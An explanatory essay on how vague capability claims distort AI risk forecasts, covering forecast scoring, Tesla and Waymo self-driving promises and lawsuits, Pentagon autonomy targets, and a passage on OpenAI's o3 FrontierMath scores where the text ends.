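# How vague capability claims by companies and governments distort AI risk forecasts

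## How a company's or government's claim enters a forecast

A forecast of AI risk is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm by some date, or to gain an ability that would make the harm possible. Academic researchers, think tanks, government analysts and members of forecasting websites publish these estimates. Most rest on a judgment about the capabilities of AI systems today and in two or ten years.

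Outsiders find that judgment hard to make alone, because the companies that build the strongest systems see them first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, argues that these companies are best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research, and that outsiders working from indirect signs would do far worse. So forecasters rely on what companies and governments announce.

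Many of these announcements are *vague capability claims*, statements about what AI can or will do that several quite different outcomes would make true. Suppose a company says that its AI will do the work of a junior accountant by 2028. Before a forecaster can use that claim, somebody has to turn it into a test that observers can apply and agree on, which forecasters call *operationalisation*. At least six parts of the claim can be interpreted in different ways.

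### What can stretch in a claim

A claim that an AI system matches a junior accountant can leave open which tasks it covers. Junior accountants post entries and reconcile accounts, but they also phone clients who have lost their receipts, and an AI system might manage the bookkeeping but not the calls. The claim can also leave open whether the comparison is with an average trainee in the first month or a good one after a year, and how long the human gets. Even people who set out to be exact can leave both the tasks and the comparison unclear. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AI levels that runs up to "Superhuman". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out that their paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to measure human performance.

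An announcement can easily leave out how much human help a system had. A company could use the same words to describe a system that turns raw bank statements into finished accounts on its own and one whose supervisor splits up the job and corrects it halfway through, though the first is much more capable. The success rate matters about as much. An AI that gets half the sets of accounts right makes a good demonstration but is too unreliable for filing taxes. Researchers who report a system's *time horizon* at least have to state the rate, because the term means the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate.

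Even a deadline such as "by 2028" can be ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it measurably affects jobs or security. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The outcome of a forecast also depends on the *resolver*, the person or body that decides whether the event has happened. The company, its customers and the accountants' professional body might reach three different verdicts on the same product.

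The term *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is vague in all six places. It refers to AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and it has no agreed test. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves readers to decide what "highly", "outperform" and "most" mean. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he and the interviewer would "probably not agree on the month or even the year" that AGI arrived.

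Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, describes a check for vague questions called the clairvoyance test in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015). A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer yes or no without asking what it meant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was in the audience, complained that people kept demanding to know what year computers would reach human-level intelligence and got angry when he called the question ill-formed. Tetlock agreed that the question fails the test.

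When a forecast describes an event vaguely, people can disagree about whether it happened. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, took 237 predictions from fourteen published documents on world politics, including two US National Intelligence Estimates. One prediction was that Iran's nuclear crisis would likely end with "Tehran eventually backing down". It is unclear whether a negotiated settlement would count. The researchers asked independent raters, who had not seen the documents, whether each event had occurred. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time, compared with a little over half for two people guessing at random in the same proportions of yes and no. Fifty of the 237 events were left without an outcome, even though the researchers accepted a single rater's verdict when the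 other did not know.

The same study also shows that vague predictions can sometimes be scored. The researchers had panels of readers interpret the wording and raters look up the facts, which let them score the remaining 187 predictions. They found the documents reasonably accurate, and adjusting for the raters' likely mistakes barely changed the result. However, few people who read a company's announcement will put in that much work.

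### Vague words for a probability

A speaker can also have a clear event in mind but leave the listener to guess how probable it is, by using phrases such as "high risk", "likely" or "a real chance". Either kind of vagueness can occur without the other. For example, "a 70% chance of AGI by 2030" gives an exact probability for a vaguely defined event.

In 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds they meant. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65–35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers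 ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

Kent proposed a chart that tied five phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and so on down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. Kent called the colleagues who resisted "the poets", and one of them replied that the chart gave language a false precision. Kent gave up on getting the chart printed in the back of every estimate. In a footnote to the essay, Kent also noted that "could" is ambiguous. An analyst who writes that the Soviets could develop a certain radar may mean that it might happen, or only that they have the means. The claim "This model could help a novice build a weapon" has the same two readings, and they call for different forecasts.

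Later evidence suggests that Kent's board was not unusual. Tetlock reports that people interpret "could" or "might", read in isolation, as anything from about 10% to about 85%. He argues that prominent pundits benefit from this because they can appear to make risky predictions without doing so. Sometimes readers mostly err in the same direction. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the odds of success at about 30% and wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as favourable, as many people would. In a poll described in *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, interpretations of "fair chance" ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

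### Keeping score

Researchers can test whether numbers would have done better, but not from a single forecast. In the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a prediction market that put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down Obamacare. When the court upheld the law, a columnist declared the forecast wrong, although it had implied a 25% chance of that outcome.

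*Calibration* is the match, over many forecasts, between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% occur. But a forecaster who knows that three questions in ten usually come out "yes" can answer 30% every time and be perfectly calibrated without showing which events are more likely than others. The *Brier score* also reflects how well a forecaster makes that distinction. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. Friedman and colleagues illustrate it with a 60% forecast that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would fall by the end of 2018. That forecast scores 0.16 if he falls and 0.36 if he stays. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

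Tetlock (2015) explains in the second session of *Edge Master Class 2015* that the rule also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, began competing in 2011 in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Each year it named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters *superforecasters*, and most of them stayed ahead of the rest in later years. The word now refers to anyone with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, whatever their record on AI. The team also built *aggregate forecasts*, which combine many people's forecasts into one, often by taking the median.

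Aggregation helps most when people know different things. Tetlock imagines a president whose advisers all say there is a 75% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a particular compound. If they have all seen the same evidence, the president effectively has one estimate of 75%. If one has satellite images, another has intercepted calls and a third has spies on the ground, the combined estimate should be higher than 75%, because the advisers reached their estimates from separate evidence. A hundred forecasters who have all read the same company's blog post are more like the advisers who saw the same evidence. Taking the median of their forecasts cancels out their individual errors but doesn't correct any error they share.

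Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when the odds are vague. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made on 380 questions about world politics, rounded each one to the middle of a coarse category, as if the forecaster had used a phrase instead of a number, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Using two categories corresponds to verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Using three corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence.

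| Rounded to | All forecasters: mean (median) | Superforecasters: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Official US seven-phrase scale | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three categories | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two categories | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The superforecasters' percentages look alarming partly because their scores were already so close to zero, so the medians are the safer guide. Even so, vague odds reduce the best forecasters' accuracy most. The top row matters as much as the bottom one. When a published scale ties seven phrases to numbers, ordinary forecasters lose almost no accuracy by using words, which is roughly what Kent had hoped for.

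Two features of the study limit how far it applies to AI. Its volunteers forecast 76 days ahead on average, while many AI risk forecasts run for years. The organisers also wrote every question so that judges could record an outcome, so the study measures how much vague odds reduce accuracy for clearly defined events, but not for vague ones. It may also understate that reduction, because the rounding always puts a forecast in the right category, and Kent's readers did not always do so.

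### Three routes from claim to forecast

A company's claim can enter a forecast as evidence. A forecaster hears that the head of an AI laboratory expects AGI within two years, and raises the probability. Sarma and colleagues reason partly in this way when they note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, place AGI one to four years away, and call this possibility an argument for urgency. The speaker may know things that outsiders do not, but may also be announcing a plan, and announcing a plan can help make it happen. At Tetlock's class, Brooks cited Moore's law, the prediction that computer chips would steadily grow more powerful. On Brooks's account, Gordon Moore drew a line through five data points, and the industry then worked for decades to keep up with the trend.

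A company's claim can also supply the definition that a forecast uses. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, wording they describe as similar to OpenAI's charter. A company whose progress is being forecast has therefore helped to phrase the question. Phrasing can greatly change the forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Company safety frameworks also define *danger thresholds*, the capability levels at which they require stronger safeguards. A forecaster who asks when AI will reach one adopts the company's description of it.

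A claim can also be used to judge whether a forecast came true. Forecasting platforms settle each question by its *resolution criteria*, the written rules for what counts as yes. If the resolver has to go by a company's announcement, forecasters are predicting an announcement. Criteria that avoid this have a different drawback. Sarma and colleagues point out that platforms such as Metaculus have to choose something checkable, which is usually narrower than what people mean by AGI and so easier to achieve. They say this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

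One sentence from the invented accounting company could enter a forecast in all three ways. A forecaster could read the announcement, conclude that the event is likely, and take the definition of the event from it. In 2028 the question could then be resolved on the basis of a press release. The forecaster would get an excellent Brier score even though nobody had found out whether the AI can do the accounts.

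### What vagueness does to the numbers

Suppose the accounting claim has a loose reading (the AI prepares simple accounts while a human checks them) and a strict one (it does the whole job alone, as reliably as a trainee). All the numbers from here on are invented. The claim has a 0.9 probability of coming true on the loose reading and 0.2 on the strict one. If a forecaster cannot tell which reading the resolver will use and gives each an even chance, the forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

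A forecast of 0.55 is reasonable for the resolver's verdict, but it misleads a reader who takes it as the probability of the strict event, perhaps because an AI that works unsupervised is the dangerous kind. It is 35 points too high for the strict event and 35 points too low for the loose one. If the resolver uses the strict reading, the forecaster can expect a Brier score of about 0.28, against 0.16 for someone who knew the reading in advance and said 0.2. The size of the distortion depends on the probability the forecaster gives to the loose reading. If that probability is one in ten, the forecast is 0.27, only 7 points above the probability of the strict event.

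*Bias* means that errors lean in one direction on average. If platforms regularly settle questions on the loose reading while the public takes the numbers to be about the strict one, published forecasts will consistently overstate the probability of the strict event, and adding more forecasters will not help. *Noise* is scatter, as with Kent's board members, whose private odds ranged from 20% to 80%. Averaging their numbers would have helped. A forecast without an agreed outcome is a different problem, because no one can tell whether it was biased, noisy or accurate. Lehner and colleagues expect that, in hindsight, forecasters will remember "fair chance" as having meant a low probability when the event did not happen and a high one when it did.

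When a forecaster treats a company's claim as evidence, how far the forecast should move depends on how likely the company would be to make the claim if it were true and if it were false. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is within a year of some capability, and the company then announces, in loose terms, that it is. Suppose also that the company would make this announcement with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The second figure is high because wording this loose is rarely plainly wrong and it pleases investors. The forecaster's probability should then rise from 20% to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27%.

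A forecaster might treat the announcement as a careful measurement that would come out positive with probability 0.9 if the capability were near and 0.1 if it were not. That forecaster would arrive at 69%, which is 42 points above the correct figure of 27%. When three companies say the same thing, the correct figure rises to 46% if each has its own evidence, but stays at 27% if two of them are repeating the first.

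A forecaster who ignores the claim stays at 20%, which is 7 points too low. Ignoring companies also causes a less obvious error when they make no claim. Because this company makes claims so freely, its silence is evidence too, and on the same assumptions it should lower the forecast to 6%. A forecaster who ignores the silence stays at 20%, which is 14 points too high.

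## Driverless vehicles: carmakers' dates and Pentagon targets

Companies have been giving dates for driverless cars since at least 2012. Most of those dates have passed, so anyone can compare the promises with the results, though vague wording makes this difficult. In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that the company would launch "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June". Tesla launched a paid service in Austin on 22 June. The driver's seat was empty, but an employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button that could stop the car. Musk was right about the month, the city and the fare, but whether the whole prediction came true depends on whether a service can be called "unsupervised" with that employee in the car.

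### The SAE levels

In 2014 SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, published a more exact vocabulary, a scale that sorts driving features by how the human and the system divide the work.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
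| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and stops safely by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

A person using a Level 2 system is still the driver, even if they haven't touched the wheel for an hour. At Level 3 and above, the system is driving whenever it is switched on.

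The scale specifies how much human help a car needs, but not the range of conditions it can handle or how well it drives. The "limited conditions" of Level 4 could be six streets on a dry afternoon or most of a country in any weather. The company assigns the level based on what its designers intend a feature to do, so a Level 4 car can still drive badly.

SAE's standard advises against terms such as "self-driving" and "autonomous", but companies still use them. Tesla's "full self-driving" has covered three levels. In 2016 Musk told reporters that every new Tesla had the hardware for Level 5. In July 2023 he predicted full self-driving by the end of the year and described it as "what you would call four or five". The product Tesla sells under that name is Level 2. Musk has also promised that the software would be "feature complete", which, as InsideEVs points out, doesn't necessarily mean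 Level 4 or 5. A car could attempt every kind of manoeuvre and still need a driver to intervene in some of them.

"Driverless" can mean that the driver's seat is empty, that the whole car is empty, or that nobody is helping remotely either. "Robotaxi" usually suggests a Level 4 taxi, but Tesla also uses the name for its service in the San Francisco Bay Area, where every car has a human driver.

### Promises that have come due

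Musk has made dated predictions about self-driving every year since 2013. The dates for about thirty of them have passed, and all but a handful of those predictions were wrong. Other companies made fewer promises, but their record is not much better.

| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this" | 2017 | Members of the public began riding in Phoenix in 2017, with an employee at the wheel. Google's successor company, Waymo, opened driverless rides to everyone there in 2020 |
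| Nissan, August 2013 | "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles by the year 2020" | 2020 | From 2019 Nissan sold a Level 2 system that allowed hands-off motorway driving |
| Musk, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | 2017 | Missed |
| Ford, August 2016 | a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021" | 2021 | Missed. Argo AI, the developer Ford had backed, closed in 2022 |
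| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | autonomous fleets will provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | 2021 | Missed. Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Musk, October 2016 | a drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed. Tesla's first robotaxis carried passengers in 2025 |
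| Musk, July 2025 | "autonomous ride hailing in probably half the population of the U.S." | 2025 | Missed. Tesla served Austin and the Bay Area, with an employee in the car |
| Musk, January 2026 | fully autonomous cars in "between a quarter and half of the United States" | 2026 | In early December, parts of eight metropolitan areas |

The verdict in some of these rows depends on how vague wording is read. Nissan could fairly say that it kept its promise, because "Autonomous Drive" was its own term and it could decide what the term covered. Brin's prediction came true on time if "experience this" includes riding with an employee at the wheel, and three years late if it doesn't. Ford named an SAE level, a use and a year, so it clearly missed its target.

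But most of Musk's predictions in the table were fairly clear. He gave a specific number of robotaxis, one million, and his prediction of a coast-to-coast drive without touching the controls comes close to passing Tetlock's clairvoyance test. Those predictions failed because Musk was far too optimistic, and better definitions would not have helped anyone who believed them. The vagueness often came later, as he scaled back a promise. Electrek (2022), a news site that covers electric cars, describes how Musk went from promising a million robotaxis by the end of the year to promising a million people with the test version of Full Self-Driving, and then to promising access for any North American customer who had paid for it. The test version was Level 2 software. A reader who followed only the phrase "self-driving" might have thought the company was keeping to its schedule.

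The predictions that came true were mostly narrow. In June 2025, Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house by the 28th of that month, and one did, over about 15 miles.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, also fell well short of its own early numbers. In 2018 it said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars to its service in the first two years of production, enough for a potential one million trips a day. In October 2026 it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 70,000 a day. Waymo had not strictly broken a promise, since "up to 20,000" includes every smaller number.

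### Tesla and Waymo in late 2026

Waymo now runs a large Level 4 service with nobody from the company in the car. It had opened to the public in 14 US cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Alphabet's chief executive gave the number as 15 in October. Late that month, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in a week, across the Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). State data, a firmer measure of the service's size, show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone, although Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

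A forecasting question can be hard to resolve even when the service it asks about is running. Compton reported on 2 September that Waymo had opened public access in San Diego and Tampa and was gradually letting in people who had signed up. On 14 October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that "starting today" anyone in those two cities could download the app and hail a ride, but it also said in that post that it had opened its service there earlier in the year. If a question had asked whether Waymo would be open to the public in San Diego by the end of September, two careful resolvers could have given opposite answers.

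Tesla's service is newer, and most of its service areas cover only small parts of their cities. By November 2026 its taxis ran without an employee on board in parts of Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, where the service area covered 24 square miles. Tesla's taxis had driven over 3.3 million miles without a supervisor in the car by October. The number of Tesla robotaxis on Texas's register of automated vehicles grew quickly, from 1,302 in November, when Tesla overtook Waymo's 1,297, to 1,958 on 4 December. The register lists vehicles that are allowed to operate, so some may not be carrying passengers.

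Tesla's change from supervised to unsupervised driving had no clear date. Tesla took the employees out of some of its Austin robotaxis in January 2026. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) could conclude only that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running on its own. The cars Tesla sells to the public still have Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. The claim "Tesla has achieved full self-driving" is therefore true of some of its taxis but not of its customers' cars.

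Cars with no employee on board can still get human help remotely. Under the SAE standard, a remote worker who steers the car is driving it, but one who only advises a stuck car is not. Waymo says that its remote staff answer questions from the car, which stays in control. In 2023 the head of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, said that its cars were getting remote help 2–4% of the time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by Tesla's remote operators in federal crash reports and argues that they cast doubt on the company's claim to Level 4. Five cases are weak evidence either way. Crash reports leave out ordinary trips, so they cannot show how often the operators step in, and an intervention counts against Level 4 only if the car needed it to stay safe.

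### What the law allows companies to claim

American investors can sue a company that misleads them, but the law gives companies considerable room for optimism. Courts treat some statements as *puffery*, meaning praise or optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A 1995 federal law also created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. The law firm Proskauer explains that it protects such statements if they come with meaningful warnings, or if the speaker does not know they are false or misleading. The reasoning is that companies must be able to discuss their plans without being sued each time they fall short.

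The safe harbour can cover an exact promise as well as a vague one. In 2017 Tesla and Musk made statements about the company's ability to produce 5,000 cars a week. Investors sued, and pointed out that factory staff had told Musk the goal was unreasonable. The law firm Davis Polk reports in *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* that the court held in 2021 that the safe harbour can protect such goals if the company attaches meaningful warnings, and that disagreement inside the company does not by itself prove an intent to deceive.

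In a later case about self-driving itself, investors alleged that Tesla and Musk had misled them from 2019 to 2023 about how safe and capable it was and when it would be ready. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case in September 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), most of the statements fell under the safe harbour, were too general to support a lawsuit, or were not false when Musk made them. Claims Journal's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (2024) quotes one of the alleged overstatements, an assurance that drivers could "go to sleep" in their cars by 2020.

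The court applied the puffery rule to particular phrases in its order, which Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes at length. Tesla had called its cars "absurdly safe" and Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, "superhuman". The investors argued that "superhuman" plainly means better than a human. The court classed both phrases as corporate optimism that nobody could objectively verify. It similarly found the statement that Full Self-Driving would arrive "aspirationally by the end of the year" too vague for an investor to rely on. Many AI forecasters would have treated that statement as evidence of when the feature would arrive.

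In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), because the investors had not adequately alleged either falsehood or an intent to deceive. It did not rely on puffery. The judges found that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved them. Musk had also called the technology "capable of zero intervention drives", but the judges found that this did not suggest the cars were already fully autonomous, because he had said that he still had to intervene. The ruling does not set a precedent. The same judges declined to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

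The point about opinions matters more to a forecaster than the one about puffery. If an honest belief is enough to protect a date legally, the date is mainly evidence of what the speaker believes. Its value as evidence about the cars depends on how accurate the speaker's past predictions have been, and Musk's record on self-driving is poor.

California reached a very different result about the same product names. Tesla had advertised "Full Self-Driving Capability" as designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that, at a hearing before the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Tesla's lawyers argued that "capabilities" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. That argument turns the product name into a forecast. The judge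 who later decided the case rejected it. According to the judge, as quoted by the Daily Dot, a reasonable consumer would probably believe, wrongly, that such a car "can travel safely without a human driver's constant, undivided attention".

The California DMV adopted the finding in December 2025. It announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licence, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla has since sued to overturn the finding, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

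The investors had to show that Musk's statements were false when made and intended to deceive. The DMV asked whether the names would mislead a buyer about the car on sale. A company can therefore get into legal trouble for a vague description of its current product but can be fairly safe making a bold prediction about the next one.

Car buyers have also sued Tesla, with less success so far. Tesla replied that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud", and that the complaint identified no specific timeline the company had promised. An appeals court threw out an order letting California customers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes this to a lack of proof that the customers had all seen the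 same statement about the cars' hardware. The ruling leaves open whether the statement was true. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

The legal protection reduces the legal risk of making a claim that turns out to be false, but this doesn't prove that companies choose vague words because of the law. Musk has made many exact predictions, several of which a lawyer would presumably have advised against. In the earlier example of the company that says a capability is a year away, the protection would raise the 0.6 probability that the company makes the announcement when it isn't true, so the announcement should change a forecast even less. When a chief executive predicts full autonomy nearly every year, one more prediction should hardly change a forecast.

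### What forecasters made of the dates

A few of the forecasts published at the time included probabilities. In early 2020 ARK Invest, an investment firm with a large holding in Tesla, gave the company a 30% chance of delivering fully autonomous driving by the end of 2024. In March 2021 it raised the estimate to 50% by the end of 2025. So one of Tesla's most enthusiastic investors doubted Musk's dates, though it grew more confident just after the deadline for a million robotaxis had passed.

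If "fully autonomous driving" means a taxi service with no employee in the car, Tesla missed the second deadline, in 2025, by about three weeks. ARK's forecasts then have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.25. Anyone who took Musk's "for sure" in 2019 as a probability of 1 would have scored 1, the worst possible result. If rides with a monitor in the passenger seat count, Tesla met the second deadline, but ARK's score for it is still 0.25, because a 50% forecast gets that score whether or not the event happens.

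AI researchers gave even later dates. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, 352 researchers gave a median date of 2027 for AI outperforming people at driving a truck. Ford, Lyft and Musk were promising that driverless cars would arrive at least five years earlier than that. The trucking company Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

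Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had objected to vague questions at Tetlock's class, published a list of dated predictions in January 2018. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major US city before 2021, even one with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours. He expected no service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within a restricted area before 2032. The first date was about right. Given how Waymo operates, the second now looks much too late, though someone judging the prediction strictly might object that Waymo's cars sometimes stop a short walk from the address. Brooks's distrust of the companies kept him from the overoptimism of 2016 but made him too pessimistic about the second service.

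In a 2016 market report, BI Intelligence, the research arm of the news site Business Insider, predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. This is the clearest example of a forecast that matched the companies' dates. Its definition included any car that could accelerate, brake and steer with "limited or no driver interaction", which covers Level 2. The forecast may well have come true by that definition, but it badly misled anyone who read only the headline and pictured cars without drivers.

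In these examples, forecasters who defined the event strictly mostly gave later dates than the companies, while the forecast with a date about as early as the companies' used a loose definition. This fits the idea that vague claims can distort a forecast more easily by affecting how the event is defined than by affecting the evidence, but four forecasters are too few to establish it.

### Congress's one third

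Congress also set targets. Section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001 made it a goal of the armed forces to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" so that one third of operational deep-strike aircraft would be unmanned by 2010, and one third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015. Deep-strike aircraft, mainly bombers, attack targets far behind enemy lines. A bomber flown remotely by a pilot on the ground would have counted towards the goal, because the act did not require autonomy.

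The armed forces missed both targets. In 2006 the Pentagon ended its joint programme for an unmanned combat jet, and in 2009 it cancelled the Army's Future Combat Systems, which included several unmanned ground vehicles. Every American heavy bomber still had a crew in 2010, and the Army had no unmanned tanks or troop carriers in service in 2015.

The military had, however, acquired many drones. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2012 that unmanned aircraft made up 31% of all US military aircraft, up from 5% in 2005. Most were Ravens, small reconnaissance planes that a soldier launches by hand. Armed Predators and Reapers were also flying over Afghanistan, but they were slow and vulnerable to air defences. The act's target covered only deep-strike aircraft, so the Pentagon could not count Ravens towards it. If the target had been one third of all military aircraft, the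 Pentagon could have announced that it had almost met it, only a year or so late. The Army also bought thousands of bomb-disposal robots, but these did not count towards the ground target, which covered only combat vehicles.

The target may still have done some good. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised a desert race for driverless vehicles partly to help meet the 2015 goal. In 2004 the best entry managed about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team from Stanford University, later started the Google project that became the robotaxi company Waymo. An announced goal can change the outcome, as in Brooks's account of Moore's law, though this one did more for taxis than for the Army.

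### Replicator

In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defence, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme meant to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon would field autonomous systems that were "attritable", or cheap enough to lose in battle, at a scale of "multiple thousands, in multiple domains, within the next 18-to-24 months". The deadline therefore fell between February and August 2025.

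Replicator's promise had a date and a rough quantity, and officials said into the programme's second year that it was on track. But the Pentagon never published a full count, and it kept part of the list of systems secret. Press reports around the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. If those reports were right, Replicator missed its target on almost any reading of "multiple thousands". The word "fielded" was also vague, since a drone could count as fielded when the manufacturer delivers it, when a unit receives it, or when soldiers have trained with it and can use it in a war.

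"Autonomous" was looser still, since Hicks had set no minimum level of autonomy. The first systems the Pentagon named included the Switchblade 600, a flying munition that can circle an area and follow a target. Its operator chooses the target and can call off the attack. The programme also bought small reconnaissance drones and uncrewed boats. Even if all of the several thousand systems had been delivered, a forecaster worried about weapons that select and attack people on their own would not have known how many of them could do that.

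## A benchmark launch: OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

A test score can mislead too, although it looks much harder to stretch than a phrase like "full self-driving". AI companies usually launch a model with a list of scores on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that many models attempt. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3 and said the model had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 to the public four months later, the institute that built the benchmark measured a score of about 10%.

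### The two scores

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula, that a program can check. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers from the internet.

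At the launch, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said that every model then on offer scored below 2%. He added that o3 could score over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. *Test-time compute* is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Chen mentioned the special settings but did not say how much computing power OpenAI had used.

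OpenAI also gave a lower score for o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, put it at 10% or less in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Glazer did not know what the higher score measured, but was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

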